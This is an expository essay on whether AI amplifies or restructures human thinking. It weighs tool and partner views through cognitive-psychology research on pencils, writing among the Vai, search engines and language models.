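# Does AI Change How People Think or Only Amplify It? The Tool Versus Partner Debate

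## The two questions in the debate

People who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects thinking disagree about what thinking with it involves. Some treat AI as an instrument, like a calculator or a search engine, that lets people do more without changing how they think. Others argue that AI takes part in the reasoning, so thinking with it is a different process from thinking alone. The disagreement runs through education research, cognitive psychology and the philosophy of mind. It is older than the current systems, as psychologists were already calling computers intellectual partners around 1990. Large language models have revived the argument. These are machine-learning models, typically neural networks, that developers train on vast amounts of text and that can then write, summarise, translate and analyse text on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

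An analyst has to report on a company's financial health and say whether to invest. Working alone, the analyst reads the accounts, picks out the ratios that matter, splits the company's performance into revenue growth, margins and use of capital, looks for figures that don't fit, and builds an argument from all this. For the next company, the analyst uses a language model and starts by deciding what to ask it. The model returns an analysis that already includes a conclusion. The analyst checks it for mistakes and gaps, notices that it leaves out a lawsuit mentioned in a footnote, changes the recommendation and signs the report. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly this pair of tasks as a sample examination for students, one part without AI and one part with it.

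Ayodele and colleagues state both views in the same paper, though they argue for only one. They describe the tool view as the dominant way of talking about AI in education. It treats AI systems as "instruments that extend human capabilities while leaving the structure of cognition intact". Someone who takes this view would say that the analyst did the same job twice, the second time with better equipment. The analyst decided what counted as a good or bad sign and made the final decision.

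Ayodele and colleagues defend the partner view, which starts from the model's contribution. The model generated inferences, weighed considerations and proposed a conclusion, and the analyst had to assess these as pieces of reasoning. On this view the analyst did a different kind of work, doing less to take accounts apart and more to frame questions and fit the analysis to facts the model lacked. They make the same claim about a physician who diagnoses a hard case first from training and memory, and then with an AI system that proposes hypotheses. They see these as two qualitatively different processes, which need different competences and go wrong in different ways.

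Each view combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is about whether AI is an instrument of somebody's reasoning or a contributor to it. The second is about whether AI amplifies or restructures thinking. Amplification means getting better results with the same mental operations, organised in the same way. Restructuring means changing which mental operations people use, how those operations connect, or what controls them. There are familiar examples of all four combinations, although it is easy to assume that a partner must restructure thinking and a tool must amplify it.

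| | Mostly amplifies thinking | Restructures thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Reading glasses: the same reading, with sharper letters | Writing: remembering and arguing become work on a text |
| **Partner** | A second clerk: twice the invoices, and both clerks check them in the old way | A good tutor: the pupil comes to tackle the problem differently |

Writing is a difficult case for the tool view, and also for Ayodele and colleagues. They write that previous technologies amplify particular capacities and preserve the architecture of cognition, but later that writing transformed how people could think, because language on paper made new forms of abstract reasoning possible. Both statements can't be true of writing unless "architecture" means something different in each. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991; also published in Spanish as *Coparticipando en el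 conocimiento*, 1992) supports the later statement. It argues that the pencil restructured the act of memorising, a point it takes from an essay by Michael Cole and Peg Griffin on cultural amplifiers. If that is right, something can be a tool and still change how people think.

Working with a partner does not always change how a person thinks. A clerk and a tutor are both human, so both are partners in the full sense. Yet a clerk who helps a colleague check invoices may not change how the colleague checks them, whereas a tutor sets out to change how the pupil works. So proof that language models truly reason would not show that they change how analysts think, nor would proof of such a change show that the model is a partner.

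A language model also has no fixed place in the table. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists several things people want from the same system: to hand off a task, to have a co-creator or sounding board, to bridge a gap in their skills, or to learn. An analyst who has the model correct spelling is close to the reading glasses. One who asks it to criticize an argument, then rebuilds the argument, is closer to the tutor's pupil. An analyst who forwards the model's draft unread falls outside the table. This is substitution, in which the AI produces the result and the person adopts it, so the gain is the AI's. Ayodele and colleagues call one likely consequence "fluent incompetence", polished output from somebody who doesn't understand it, and point out that it looks like competence to an observer.

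### What "the structure of cognition" can mean

Whether AI changes the structure of cognition depends on what "structure" means, and writers on the subject mean at least four different things by it.

The most literal sense of "structure" is a person's basic capacities and their basis in the brain. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, describe these capacities as general-purpose abilities that underlie every particular skill, such as working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and selective attention. Claims that AI alters the brain, or makes people generally less intelligent, are about structure in this sense. The tool view looks fairly safe here for now. Research on cognitive training has generally found that people improve at the tasks they practise and at little else, which suggests that the capacities are hard to change. Cash and colleagues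 infer that AI may not easily weaken them either. This inference is loose, since training studies try to improve capacities, while the worry about AI is that disuse will weaken them. Cash and colleagues also leave open what might happen after decades of reliance on AI, or when reliance begins in early childhood.

Skills, habits and strategies are much easier to change. Cash and colleagues define a skill as a learned behaviour that gets a task done, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Because practice builds and maintains skills, they expect people who hand the practice to AI to lose some of the skill or never acquire it. An analyst who hasn't examined a set of accounts in detail for two years may no longer know where to begin, even if their working memory is as good as ever. When researchers test pupils or doctors after taking the AI away, they are usually testing skills, habits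 and strategies, so a drop in scores is not by itself evidence about basic capacities. There is even less evidence that generative AI erodes some broader abilities, such as producing ideas or monitoring one's own thinking. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this erosion as "hypothesized".

Other writers mean the organisation of a single task while AI is involved in it, which may last no longer than an afternoon. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, breaks this organisation down into five relations:

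- who carries out each operation;
- who governs the work, which means setting the goal and the standards, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgement (Ru's term is cognitive governance);
- what the person takes the problem to be;
- how the operations are ordered and connected;
- which ideas still have a chance of coming up.

These can vary separately. Suppose an analyst normally retrieves figures, compares them and then makes a judgment. If the model takes over the retrieval, the sequence of steps stays the same. If the analyst still does every step but now asks the model for criticism before going back to the sources, the sequence changes. Governance is harder to see from outside. Two analysts may both receive a draft, read it and submit it, even though one judged it by standards settled beforehand and the other adopted the draft's standards.

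Ru offers a framework and some predictions, and relies on other people's studies for evidence. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported that their effort had moved from gathering information towards verifying it, and from doing tasks towards overseeing them. Kim and Mei describe a "procedural collapse" in writing with language models, in which the model first produces a complete text and the writer judges it as a whole instead of drafting and revising in steps. When Ayodele and colleagues call the physician's two diagnoses different processes, the difference at issue is mostly in this structure of the task, and the tool view is most open to challenge on this point. The way a task is organised can change considerably within two hours without any change in the analyst's memory or lasting habits.

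The last issue is where to draw the boundary of whatever does the thinking. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, considers a student who keeps careful notes on medieval history and asks where the student's learning is. Most theories would count only what is in the student's head, the "person-solo". Perkins suggests counting the student together with the notebook, the "person-plus", so that some of what the system has learned is on paper. On this account, what matters is how easily the system can access a piece of knowledge, not whether it is inside the head, though Perkins grants that even the best-indexed notebook is not quite equivalent to a good memory. Ayodele and colleagues go further, arguing that once a person and an AI system are closely enough coupled, it becomes arbitrary to ask which of them had a given thought. The extended mind thesis in philosophy also concerns this boundary, claiming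 that an outside resource can literally be part of a person's mind. Such claims are partly proposals about what to count as part of the thinker, so an experiment can make them more or less attractive but is unlikely to refute them.

Whether a change looks like amplification depends partly on whether we count the person alone or the person together with the device. When someone uses a calculator for long division, the person-solo stops performing an operation, which is a small restructuring. The person-plus still chooses the figures, divides them and interprets the answer, but a faster component now does the division. Much of the tool view's plausibility comes from counting person and device together, although this joint system is the unit that proponents of the partner view usually prefer.

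### Effects with AI and effects of AI

It also matters when a change appears. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people do and how well they do it while using it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain when they work without it. In their example, a skilled abacus user does better arithmetic with the abacus and may later do better arithmetic without it, having internalised the procedures. For the analyst, a better report written with the model is an effect with AI, while any lasting change in the analyst's ability to work without the model, for better or worse, is an effect of AI.

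A technology can transform a task without having a lasting effect on the person who uses it. Salomon and colleagues discuss Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole's study of the Vai in Liberia, who have their own script, which many people learn outside formal schooling. This let Scribner and Cole separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, which is nearly impossible elsewhere. Salomon and colleagues report that literacy itself had no cognitive consequences, except for some effects among people who taught the script. The script had only a modest role in Vai life, so the study does not show that writing never changes minds. It does show that writing's place in the table above rests mainly on effects with writing, meaning what people can do with a text in front of them, and that claims about lasting effects on the person need separate evidence.

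The distinction between effects *with* and effects *of* technology also doesn't settle whether a change is amplification or restructuring. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, describes performance during the partnership as "redefined and upgraded", which covers both. Perkins (1993) calls the same effects amplifications of the user's powers. A lasting effect can also be either kind of change. The analyst might get quicker at the old routine or learn a new one.

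The distinction does establish that a good joint result is weak evidence about the person. Salomon and colleagues saw that this affects what counts as ability, and they separate two ways of assessing it. A systemic assessment measures what person and machine produce together, while an analytic one measures the mental work the person contributes. They worried about diagnostic systems so good that a novice doctor would do little more than handle data. The pair might then do excellently on a systemic assessment even though the doctor would do poorly on an analytic one. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about generative AI, that joint performance can improve while human capacities weaken.

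The 1991 article also uses "partner" differently from Ayodele and colleagues. Salomon and colleagues counted a pocket calculator as a partner because it carries out a cognitive operation on the user's behalf. Ayodele and colleagues treat it as a standard example of a mere tool because the human decides what to calculate and interprets the result. They agree about what a calculator does but classify it differently. In the older usage, partnership required the two sides to depend on each other and to divide the work in a complementary way that develops over time. Salomon and colleagues contrasted this with machines that work *for* people, such as a clock or an autopilot. By that standard, a language model that the analyst argues with back and forth is a partner, while an AI agent that completes the whole report by itself may be less of one, even though it is the more capable system.

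Both sides of the debate use the term cognitive offloading, which is best kept separate from all these labels. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so as to reduce mental demand. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. The term applies however much of the task a person hands over and whatever they do next. Cash and colleagues imagine a student who could have AI submit the answer to a mathematics problem, go over the AI's solution afterwards, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. They expect each choice to affect the student differently.

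People can offload decisions as well as labour. Perkins observes that people who assemble a stereo from printed directions follow the directions instead of deciding each step themselves, and that this is usually wise. An analyst who uses a model for arithmetic is offloading labour, but one who relies on it to determine what makes a company worth buying gives up part of the control over the task.

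## Amplifying thinking and restructuring it

Psychologists took the idea that tools amplify the mind largely from Jerome Bruner. In *Studies in Cognitive Growth* (1966), Bruner described children as growing by taking in their culture's ways of acting, imagining and symbolising, which amplify their powers. They then develop those powers according to the uses that life in the culture has for them. Bruner drew on the anthropologist Weston La Barre, who held that human nature has changed over the past half-million years mostly because people added outside objects to their stock of adaptations, a process he called "evolution-by-prosthesis". Mathematics became a standard example of an amplifier. Bruner and Michael Cole wrote in 1971 that people who cultivate mathematical reasoning can use a whole range of technology, and that people who don't are functionally incompetent with it.

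Nine years later Cole had second thoughts. While absorbed in the work of the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria, Cole received a doctoral dissertation on travelling entertainers and artisans in Pakistan, organised around the idea of a "cultural amplifier". The idea didn't fit with the Soviet work, and Cole worked out why in *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered* (1980), written with Peg Griffin for a volume of essays in Bruner's honour. Cole and Griffin accept that people achieve more with their culture's tools than without them, but doubt that amplification produces the gain.

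In everyday speech, to amplify something is to extend it or make it more powerful. A car amplifies our ability to travel, and a microscope our ability to see. Cole and Griffin accept this definition, except that it leaves out how the extra power comes about. In the stricter sense used in physics, an amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its basic structure. A weak signal that oscillates 60 times a second comes out with the same frequency and shape but larger swings. The device turns a signal *x* into *g* times *x*, where *g* is the gain, and a numerical model of mental amplification would need some counterpart of *g*. If anything else about the signal changes, the amplifier has a defect. By the same standard, a tool that amplifies thinking must not change its structure.

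Cole and Griffin drew on Luria's idea of a functional system to argue that mental tools rarely work this way. A functional system is a set of processes that together reach a fixed goal, though the processes can change places or give way to others. Luria thought it misleading to treat planning as the function of the frontal lobes in the sense that secreting insulin is a function of the pancreas, and used breathing to explain why. Breathing involves muscles, sensory nerves and the part of the nervous system that runs without conscious control. It has to keep oxygen in the blood constant or the organism dies, but the means can vary. If the diaphragm stops working, the muscles between the ribs take over.

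Vygotsky and Luria held that remembering, planning and reasoning are functional systems too. Vygotsky argued that as children grow up, memory itself changes less than its connections with other functions. For instance, an older child might remember something by reasoning out what it must have been, while a younger one simply recalls it or doesn't.

Cole and Griffin apply this to a child with a pencil. A sixth grader who may write things down and a college student with nothing to write with each get a long list of words to remember. The sixth grader can later produce far more of the words, so the pencil amplified memory if we count only the product. But the two use different processes. The student repeats the words silently, perhaps groups them, and later searches memory for them. The child spells and writes each word, keeps the paper and reads it out. The pencil does not make the child better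 at repeating, grouping or searching. In Cole and Griffin's words, it "restructured the activity so that some index of productivity was larger".

Cole and Griffin's second example is hunting. Suppose two groups are equally good at finding deer, but one hunts with bows and the other with rifles. The rifle group will shoot more deer, but its members don't have a greater "killing ability" without their rifles, since that ability belongs to the hunter and the weapon jointly. Cole and Griffin point out that psychologists who study writing or schooling usually take the tool away, set a test, and treat the score as a measure of what the tool has done for the mind, which is like comparing archers and riflemen barehanded. Such a test can still detect skills people gained by using the tool. An archer may have learned to get close to a deer without alarming it, and would keep that skill without the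 bow. Some ten years later, Salomon and colleagues named this the distinction between effects with a technology and effects of it.

Even the number of deer killed is not a fully neutral measure, because comparing the groups by it means assuming that both want the same thing from the hunt. A community with rifles may have other ways of preserving meat and tanning hides, or more people to feed, and so a different reason to shoot.

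An experiment by Ward and Jenkins, which Cole and Griffin take from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, shows how much people's reasoning can depend on having a tool available. People judged whether seeding clouds causes rain. Some learned about the cases one at a time (seeded and it rained, seeded and it stayed dry, and so on), and fewer than one in five reached the right conclusion. Others saw the same cases summarized in a two-by-two table and were almost always right. All were literate adults, so years of reading and writing had not taught the unsuccessful group to keep such a table in their heads. With the written table, people didn't have to remember the cases and only had to make an easy comparison.

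### How an artifact changes the task

Cognitive artifacts are objects that people make to aid thinking, such as lists, calculators and computers. In 1991 Donald Norman, the cognitive scientist who introduced the term, explained why it seems natural to call them amplifiers. In what he called the system view, an observer looks at the person and the artifact together and sees them do the same task better than the person could alone. In the personal view, which is that of the person doing the work, the artifact replaces one task with another. A shopping list leaves the shopper's memory unchanged, but it replaces the task of holding twelve items in mind with writing them down, remembering to bring the list and reading it in the shop.

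A game in Norman's *Things that make us smart* (1993) makes the point without any device at all. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A has 8, 4 and 5. Player B has 2 and 3, and it is B's move. To find the right digit, B has to run through A's pairs. With 8 and 4, A would need 3, which B holds. With 8 and 5, A would need 2, which B also holds. With 4 and 5, A needs 6, and nobody has taken it, so B must. Now put the digits in a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

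| 4 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

The game is now noughts and crosses. A holds the two top corners and the centre, and B can see at a glance that the diagonal down to 6 is open. The two games have the same moves and winning positions. B's arithmetic and eyesight haven't improved, but B can now look instead of adding. Norman notes that the version with sums would be easier for a computer, because in noughts and crosses it would have to calculate whether three marks lie on a line.

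Roy Pea, who worked on computers in education, made the same argument about software. Pea's *Beyond Amplification* (1985) offers "reorganizer" as an alternative to the classical view of the computer as an amplifier of cognition. *Cognitive Technologies for Mathematics Education* (Pea, 1987) develops the idea using AlgebraLand, a program in which a student chooses an algebraic operation and the software carries it out. Its developers called it an "idea amplifier" that let students explore possible solutions faster. Pea accepts that students may work faster but thinks the larger change is in what they work on. Because they no longer work through each line by hand, they spend the lesson choosing which operation to try and judging where it led, a change that counting solved equations would not show.

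Pea adds two points that the pencil example does not show. First, people change their goals once a tool makes new things practical, so the goal may not stay fixed for long. Second, researchers can seldom predict how a particular technology will reorganise a task, so they have to try it to find out. If Pea is right, they cannot work out in advance how a language model will change an analyst's work just from what the model can do.

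Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, agrees with Cole and Griffin that writing something down and reading it later uses a different set of skills to do the memory task, rather than amplifying memory. Hutchins adds that, over time, skills that an artifact often requires tend to become highly developed, while those it displaces may atrophy. The child with the pencil would get better at spelling and might get worse at silent rehearsal. Plato's Socrates had already predicted this loss, warning that learners who relied on letters would stop using their memories. So a change that at first exists only while the tool is in use can lead to a lasting change in the person. Hutchins offers this as a general expectation and reports no measurements of it. Testing it for AI would require experiments that take the system away after a period of use.

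Hutchins also thought that computers reorganise what people do, as lists and charts do, but that unlike those artifacts they may also mimic certain aspects of human cognitive function. In AlgebraLand, the computer carried out an operation after the student chose it. A language model can also propose the operation.

### Does the pencil amplify remembering?

Cole and Griffin's argument is weakened by the idea they borrowed from Luria, that a functional system keeps its identity when its components change. Someone whose diaphragm has failed and who breathes with the rib muscles is still breathing. Remembering a list also has a goal, which is to produce the words when they are wanted, and the child with the pencil reaches it. If that goal defines remembering, then the child remembers better than the student, and it is fair to say that the pencil amplifies remembering. It is unfair only if remembering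 consists of particular components, such as rehearsal and unaided recall. Cole and Griffin identify functions by their goals when they explain Luria, but by their components when they call the child's remembering and the student's "qualitatively different activities".

They can reasonably answer that the strict definition of an amplifier requires the structure to stay the same, and that the structure of a functional system is its components and how they connect. They can then grant that the child is performing the same function and still deny that the pencil is an amplifier, just as someone breathing with the rib muscles is still breathing, but in a reorganised way. This saves the argument, but the argument now depends mostly on the strict definition, and few mental aids would count as amplifiers under it.

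If only goals count, too many things are amplification. Suppose a student wants to hand in a good essay and hands in one that a language model wrote. The student has reached the goal far more quickly than before, so this would be a very strong case of amplification. Most people would call it substitution, and the student did no writing for the model to amplify. If we look only at goals, we also can't distinguish this student from one who uses the model to check a finished draft.

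Counting only components errs in the opposite direction, because it makes the definition of restructuring too broad. A cook who moves from a paper recipe to one on a screen has changed a component, and so has a child who starts counting on fingers. If every such change restructures thinking, then AI does too, but so does almost any other tool, and we would learn nothing specific about AI from the claim.

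The disagreement also depends on how finely one divides up the work. Remembering words, with or without a pencil, involves taking them in, keeping them and bringing them back. Described in more detail, the two methods share almost no steps, since a person without a pencil rehearses and recalls the words, while a person with one spells, writes and reads them. Both descriptions are correct. Anyone who defines amplification as better results from the same mental operations has chosen to compare the component steps, and must then say how much counts as one operation.

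A workable rule is to choose a description detailed enough to capture differences in what people must learn and how they fail. The college student will forget words, especially from the middle of a long list, and more of them when tired or interrupted. The child will lose the paper or be unable to read the handwriting. Practice at silent rehearsal would not help the child, and spelling lessons would not help the student. By this rule, the pencil restructures remembering, but stronger reading glasses do not restructure reading. Perkins applies a similar test to the idea that a student and a notebook form one thinking system, asking whether describing them that way produces insights we would otherwise miss.

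The rule gives different answers for different uses of the same AI system. An analyst who has a model fetch last year's figures can misjudge a company in the same ways as before, with the small added risk that a figure is wrong. An analyst who starts from the model's finished report may miss a lawsuit that the report omits, because a fluent draft shows no gap and the analyst hasn't gone through the footnotes where the lawsuit would have turned up. This second analyst needs to be good at noticing omissions. Both analysts have the same goal, a recommendation, but training them as if they did the same job would prepare the second one badly.

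The dispute between amplification and restructuring is therefore partly about words. Two people can disagree about whether a pencil amplifies or restructures thinking, yet agree on what people score with and without one. They disagree about facts only when one expects people using the tool to make the same errors and need the same training as before, and the other does not.

Even the people who insisted that thinking is restructured found it hard to separate restructuring from amplification. Luria went to Central Asia in the early 1930s to study how thinking changed as literacy and collective farming arrived, and described the results as changes in the structure of mental processes. Cole and Griffin point out that the changes he listed (more planning, abstraction and generalisation) read like gains in intellectual power. Luria's Soviet critics read them that way too, and accused him and Vygotsky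 of portraying whole peoples as primitive. The same change in thinking can be a reorganisation to someone who studies its parts and still produce a higher score on a test.

### Writing without schools

Those who argue that AI is something new, including Ayodele and colleagues, often base their case on the claim that earlier technologies did not change the structure of thinking. Writing is the best technology for checking this, because scholars have made the strongest claims about its effect on thinking and psychologists have tested some of them.

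The classicist Eric Havelock argued that the alphabet changed the basic forms of human memory in Greece, and Jack Goody and Ian Watt credited it with new logical operations. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, raise two objections to drawing conclusions about individuals from such histories. First, changes in a culture are weak evidence of changes in the minds of its members. Second, even if a way of reasoning first arose through writing, people may since have learned to pass it on by talking. A child born into a literate society might pick it up from a teacher's questions, or from television, without writing anything. So a tool could change how a whole society thinks while having very little effect on a person who uses it.

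Psychologists' own evidence had a different flaw, because it could not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield had compared Wolof children who went to school with children who did not, and found that the schoolchildren more readily regrouped objects by a new attribute and could explain why the objects belonged together. Greenfield attributed this to written language, but school involves much besides reading and writing.

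Scribner and Cole studied literacy among the Vai, who had their own script. It was about 150 years old at the time of the study and had a character for each syllable. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read it, having learned from friends and relatives. They used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of who had given what at a funeral. Others had learned to read Arabic, mostly for the Qur'an, and a small group had learned English at school. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's research group, the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, puts the shares at about 20 per cent for Vai, 16 per cent for Arabic and 6 per cent for English.

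Scribner and Cole first tested the large claims. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), they report giving more than 700 Vai adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like the ones behind the earlier theories. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all.

They then tested a narrower idea, that learning to read makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to tell an object from its name, define words, reason through syllogisms and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Script readers had a small advantage on a few tasks, most clearly in explaining grammatical mistakes. Performance on one task barely predicted performance on another, which is hard to explain if all the tasks draw on a single awareness of language. LCHC suggest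 more simply that script readers explained grammatical mistakes better because they often argued about whether a phrase in a letter was in proper Vai.

After a year of mostly negative results, Scribner and Cole reversed their method. They watched what people did with the script, worked out which skills this took, and built tests around them. The most common use was writing letters, which have to make sense to somebody far away. So the researchers taught people a simple board game, in which two players race counters over coloured stripes, and asked them to explain it to a listener who did not know it and had no board to look at. They also asked people to dictate a letter about the game. Script readers gave much more information in both tasks. They also tended to open by saying what kind of thing they would describe, as Vai letters do.

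Another test was based on a difficulty in reading the Vai script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, even though tone changes meaning in Vai. Readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they recognise the words. The researchers therefore played recordings of slowly spoken sentences, with pauses either between words or between syllables, and asked listeners to repeat and understand them. Readers had no advantage when the pauses were between words, but the most practised readers did better than everyone else, including less experienced readers, when the pauses were between syllables.

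LCHC describe a third test, with picture puzzles. In one, people saw pictures of a chicken and a paddle and had to answer "waterside", because the Vai words for "chicken" and "paddle" combine, with some change of sound, into the word for that place. People who could read the Vai script were very good at this. Those who could not read solved about half of the puzzles and had the most trouble when several sounds had to change.

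Nobody had to write during these tasks, except to take down the dictated letter, so the results are effects of writing and not only effects with it. Salomon and colleagues understate these effects when they report almost no cognitive consequences. But the effects were limited to skills close to the practices that seem to have produced them. Reading the Vai script did not lead to abstract thinking, verbal reasoning or general awareness of language, and some people who could not read scored high on every task.

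The study has two limits that matter for any comparison with AI. First, Scribner and Cole compared people who had learned the script with people who had not, and learning it depended on personal interest. People who already liked explaining things may have been keener to learn. Second, the Vai used their script for few purposes. Scribner and Cole expected that where a society uses writing for many kinds of task, the skills would spread to more of them, until theories of specific skills and of general ability predicted much the same results. On that reasoning, the narrow effects of a script used for letters and ledgers are a poor guide to the effects of a system that people use for letters, ledgers, medical questions and code. The study's method still applies to AI: researchers can find out what people repeatedly do with the technology and test for the skills involved.

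Some of schooling's apparent effect on thinking may come from the tests used to measure it. In Yucatán, Cole, Donald Sharp and Charles Lave found that people with and without schooling did equally well on tasks built on everyday relations between things. People with schooling did better when the task required classifying things by category or using special strategies for memorising. The researchers compared this with testing carpenters. A master carpenter measures and saws well, but nobody would expect this skill to make someone a good electrician, or take it as evidence of a more highly developed general ability to measure.

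*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of 63 Brazilian and Portuguese adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned in childhood. The better people read, the more strongly an area at the back of the left hemisphere responded to written words, and the more written sentences engaged the network that handles speech. Regions that process speech sounds also responded more strongly in readers, while the area specialised in words responded slightly less to faces. Much of this held for people who had learned to read as adults and had not gone to school as children, so childhood schooling cannot be the whole explanation.

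The findings fit an account that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls enculturation, in which older neural circuits are reused for new skills such as reading and mathematics. They also limit how safely the tool view can be applied to the brain, because even an ordinary tool, very unlike a conversational partner, is associated with measurable differences in how the brain processes sight and speech. The study compared different people at one time, so other differences between them may explain some of the results. A changed response to words is also not a change in general intelligence or working memory, and neither were the skills of Vai letter writers.

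So the claim that earlier tools left thinking intact is true only for some kinds of structure. There is no good evidence that writing raised people's general capacity to reason. But it did reorganise tasks such as remembering and comparing, it seems to have given people particular skills, and the brains of readers differ from those of people who never learned to read. This is evidence against the tool view if that view means that instruments never change how people think. It also means that Ayodele and colleagues cannot set AI apart by its power to restructure thinking. They need a feature that writing lacks, and they point to the model's ability to contribute inferences of its own.

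### Search engines and memory

Search engines are more like today's chatbots, and the best-known experiments on them appeared in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words related to computers and searching. The researchers took this to mean that people think of looking up an answer when they don't know it.

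In another experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. The second group later recalled more of the statements. Telling people to remember the statements made little difference. In the last experiment, the computer saved each statement in a folder with a name like "facts" or "data", and people recalled the folder better than the statement. The comparison favored the folders, though, because there were only a few to choose from and the researchers gave a hint about the statement when they asked where it was.

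The typing experiments show what people do when they expect a file to keep something for them. No participant used a search engine, so applying the results to Google is an inference.

The replication record is mixed. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found an effect in the original direction for 13. The one experiment they repeated from *Google Effects on Memory*, on naming colours, was among the eight that failed. That failure doesn't affect the paper's results on saved and erased statements, which came from a different procedure. Joanna Schooler and Benjamin Storm used that procedure in a 2021 paper and found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they regard the saving as reliable. This condition makes sense, because a person who doubts that a file will still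 be there has a reason to learn what is in it.

The more dependable of the two findings is that people put less effort into memorising what they trust a machine to keep. In terms of the functional system, the goal of having the fact when needed stays the same, but remembering where to find the fact partly replaces remembering the fact itself. This restructures the task, on a small scale and within a single session. It does not show whether the same people could memorise the statements if they had to, but the group who expected the computer to erase everything did memorise more of them.

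Cecutti, Chemero and Lee (2021), in *Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it*, reviewed findings of this kind and found no clear evidence that digital technology does lasting harm to cognitive abilities. They distinguish short-term effects from long-term ones, and Big Think quotes them as saying that relying on outside tools when they are available is not the same as losing the ability to do without them.

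The University of Cincinnati titled its 2021 news item about the paper *Smart technology is not making us dumber*, but Cecutti and colleagues concluded only that there is no clear evidence of harm. Experiments that last an hour could not have found much lasting harm even if there were some. The paper also came out the year before ChatGPT, when the question was mainly about smartphones, search engines and the habit of using several media at once. People using a search engine at that time still had to read and weigh the pages it found and draft an argument themselves.

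Cecutti and colleagues also suggest that digital technology may be changing the main ways people think. Anthony Chemero, a co-author, describes this as a change in "the ways in which we engage our biological cognitive abilities". This is hard to test because it concerns what people usually do, not what they can do. Someone who can memorise a poem as well as ever but hasn't tried in ten years would score normally on a memory test. To detect the change, researchers would have to record repeatedly, over years, how people do ordinary tasks when nobody has told them which method to use.

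## Arguments for AI as participant and as instrument

Each side in this debate sees the other's view as dominant or becoming so. Ayodele and colleagues argue against a tool view that they consider dominant. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan considers this way of thinking mistaken and increasingly dominant.

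### The participant argument

Ayodele and colleagues make their case in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. Earlier tools, such as the calculator, work on the objects of thought and leave the thinking to the person.
2. A language model generates inferences, builds arguments, weighs considerations and proposes conclusions.
3. Whatever does these things takes part in thinking as a process.
4. So a language model is a participant in thinking, and "tool" is the wrong word for it.

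The line Ayodele and colleagues draw between objects and process is hard to defend where they place it. Someone who multiplies 7 by 9 in their head is thinking, so a calculator that does the multiplication takes over part of the process. Statistical software takes over more, as they concede. But a calculator gives its user only the answer, 63, with no reasons to question, whereas an analyst who reads that a company's margins fell because of one-off costs can ask whether the costs really were one-off.

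Ayodele and colleagues have this difference in mind when they write that people treat a model's outputs as "cognitive contributions to be evaluated, refined, or rejected". The same difference explains how they expect people's work to change. In their revision of Bloom's taxonomy, a standard list of educational objectives, a student working with AI selects and validates facts the AI retrieves instead of retrieving them. The student also learns to tell real insight from mimicry rather than to explain, and specifies a procedure and checks that the AI applied it properly rather than carrying it out.

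Still, evaluating something as reasoning doesn't make its source a participant. The reader of a newspaper column also weighs its arguments and accepts or rejects them, but the columnist did the reasoning, not the newspaper. A language model's analysis of a company has no such author. Either the model did the reasoning, or it reassembled reasoning that people had already done in the texts it learned from. The argument for AI as participant holds only if the model does the reasoning at least some of the time.

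When Ayodele and colleagues say that AI participates in thinking, they mean that it performs a certain function in the process, which doesn't require the model to understand anything. They warn that students may credit AI with forms of understanding it does not possess, and they write that it can produce text that sounds like understanding "without any underlying grasp".

Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, make a narrower claim that depends on the kind of mental work people hand over. They think it is fair to compare AI with calculators and search engines when people offload retrieval or a fixed procedure, which is often a sensible trade. They find the comparison misleading when people offload integrative reasoning, such as synthesis, argument and evaluation. Any loss from earlier tools was arguably confined to particular skills, but someone who hands over integrative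 reasoning skips the effort that builds the ability to reason about a subject at all. Klein and Klein call the resulting dependency a "hollowed mind".

By this standard, an analyst who has the model fetch last year's figures is using it much like a calculator, but one who asks it whether the figures justify an investment is not. Researchers can test this more easily than a claim about AI in general, because they can vary the task and keep the system the same. But it gives less support to the idea of AI as a partner, because handing over all the integrative reasoning is what was earlier termed substitution, not thinking together.

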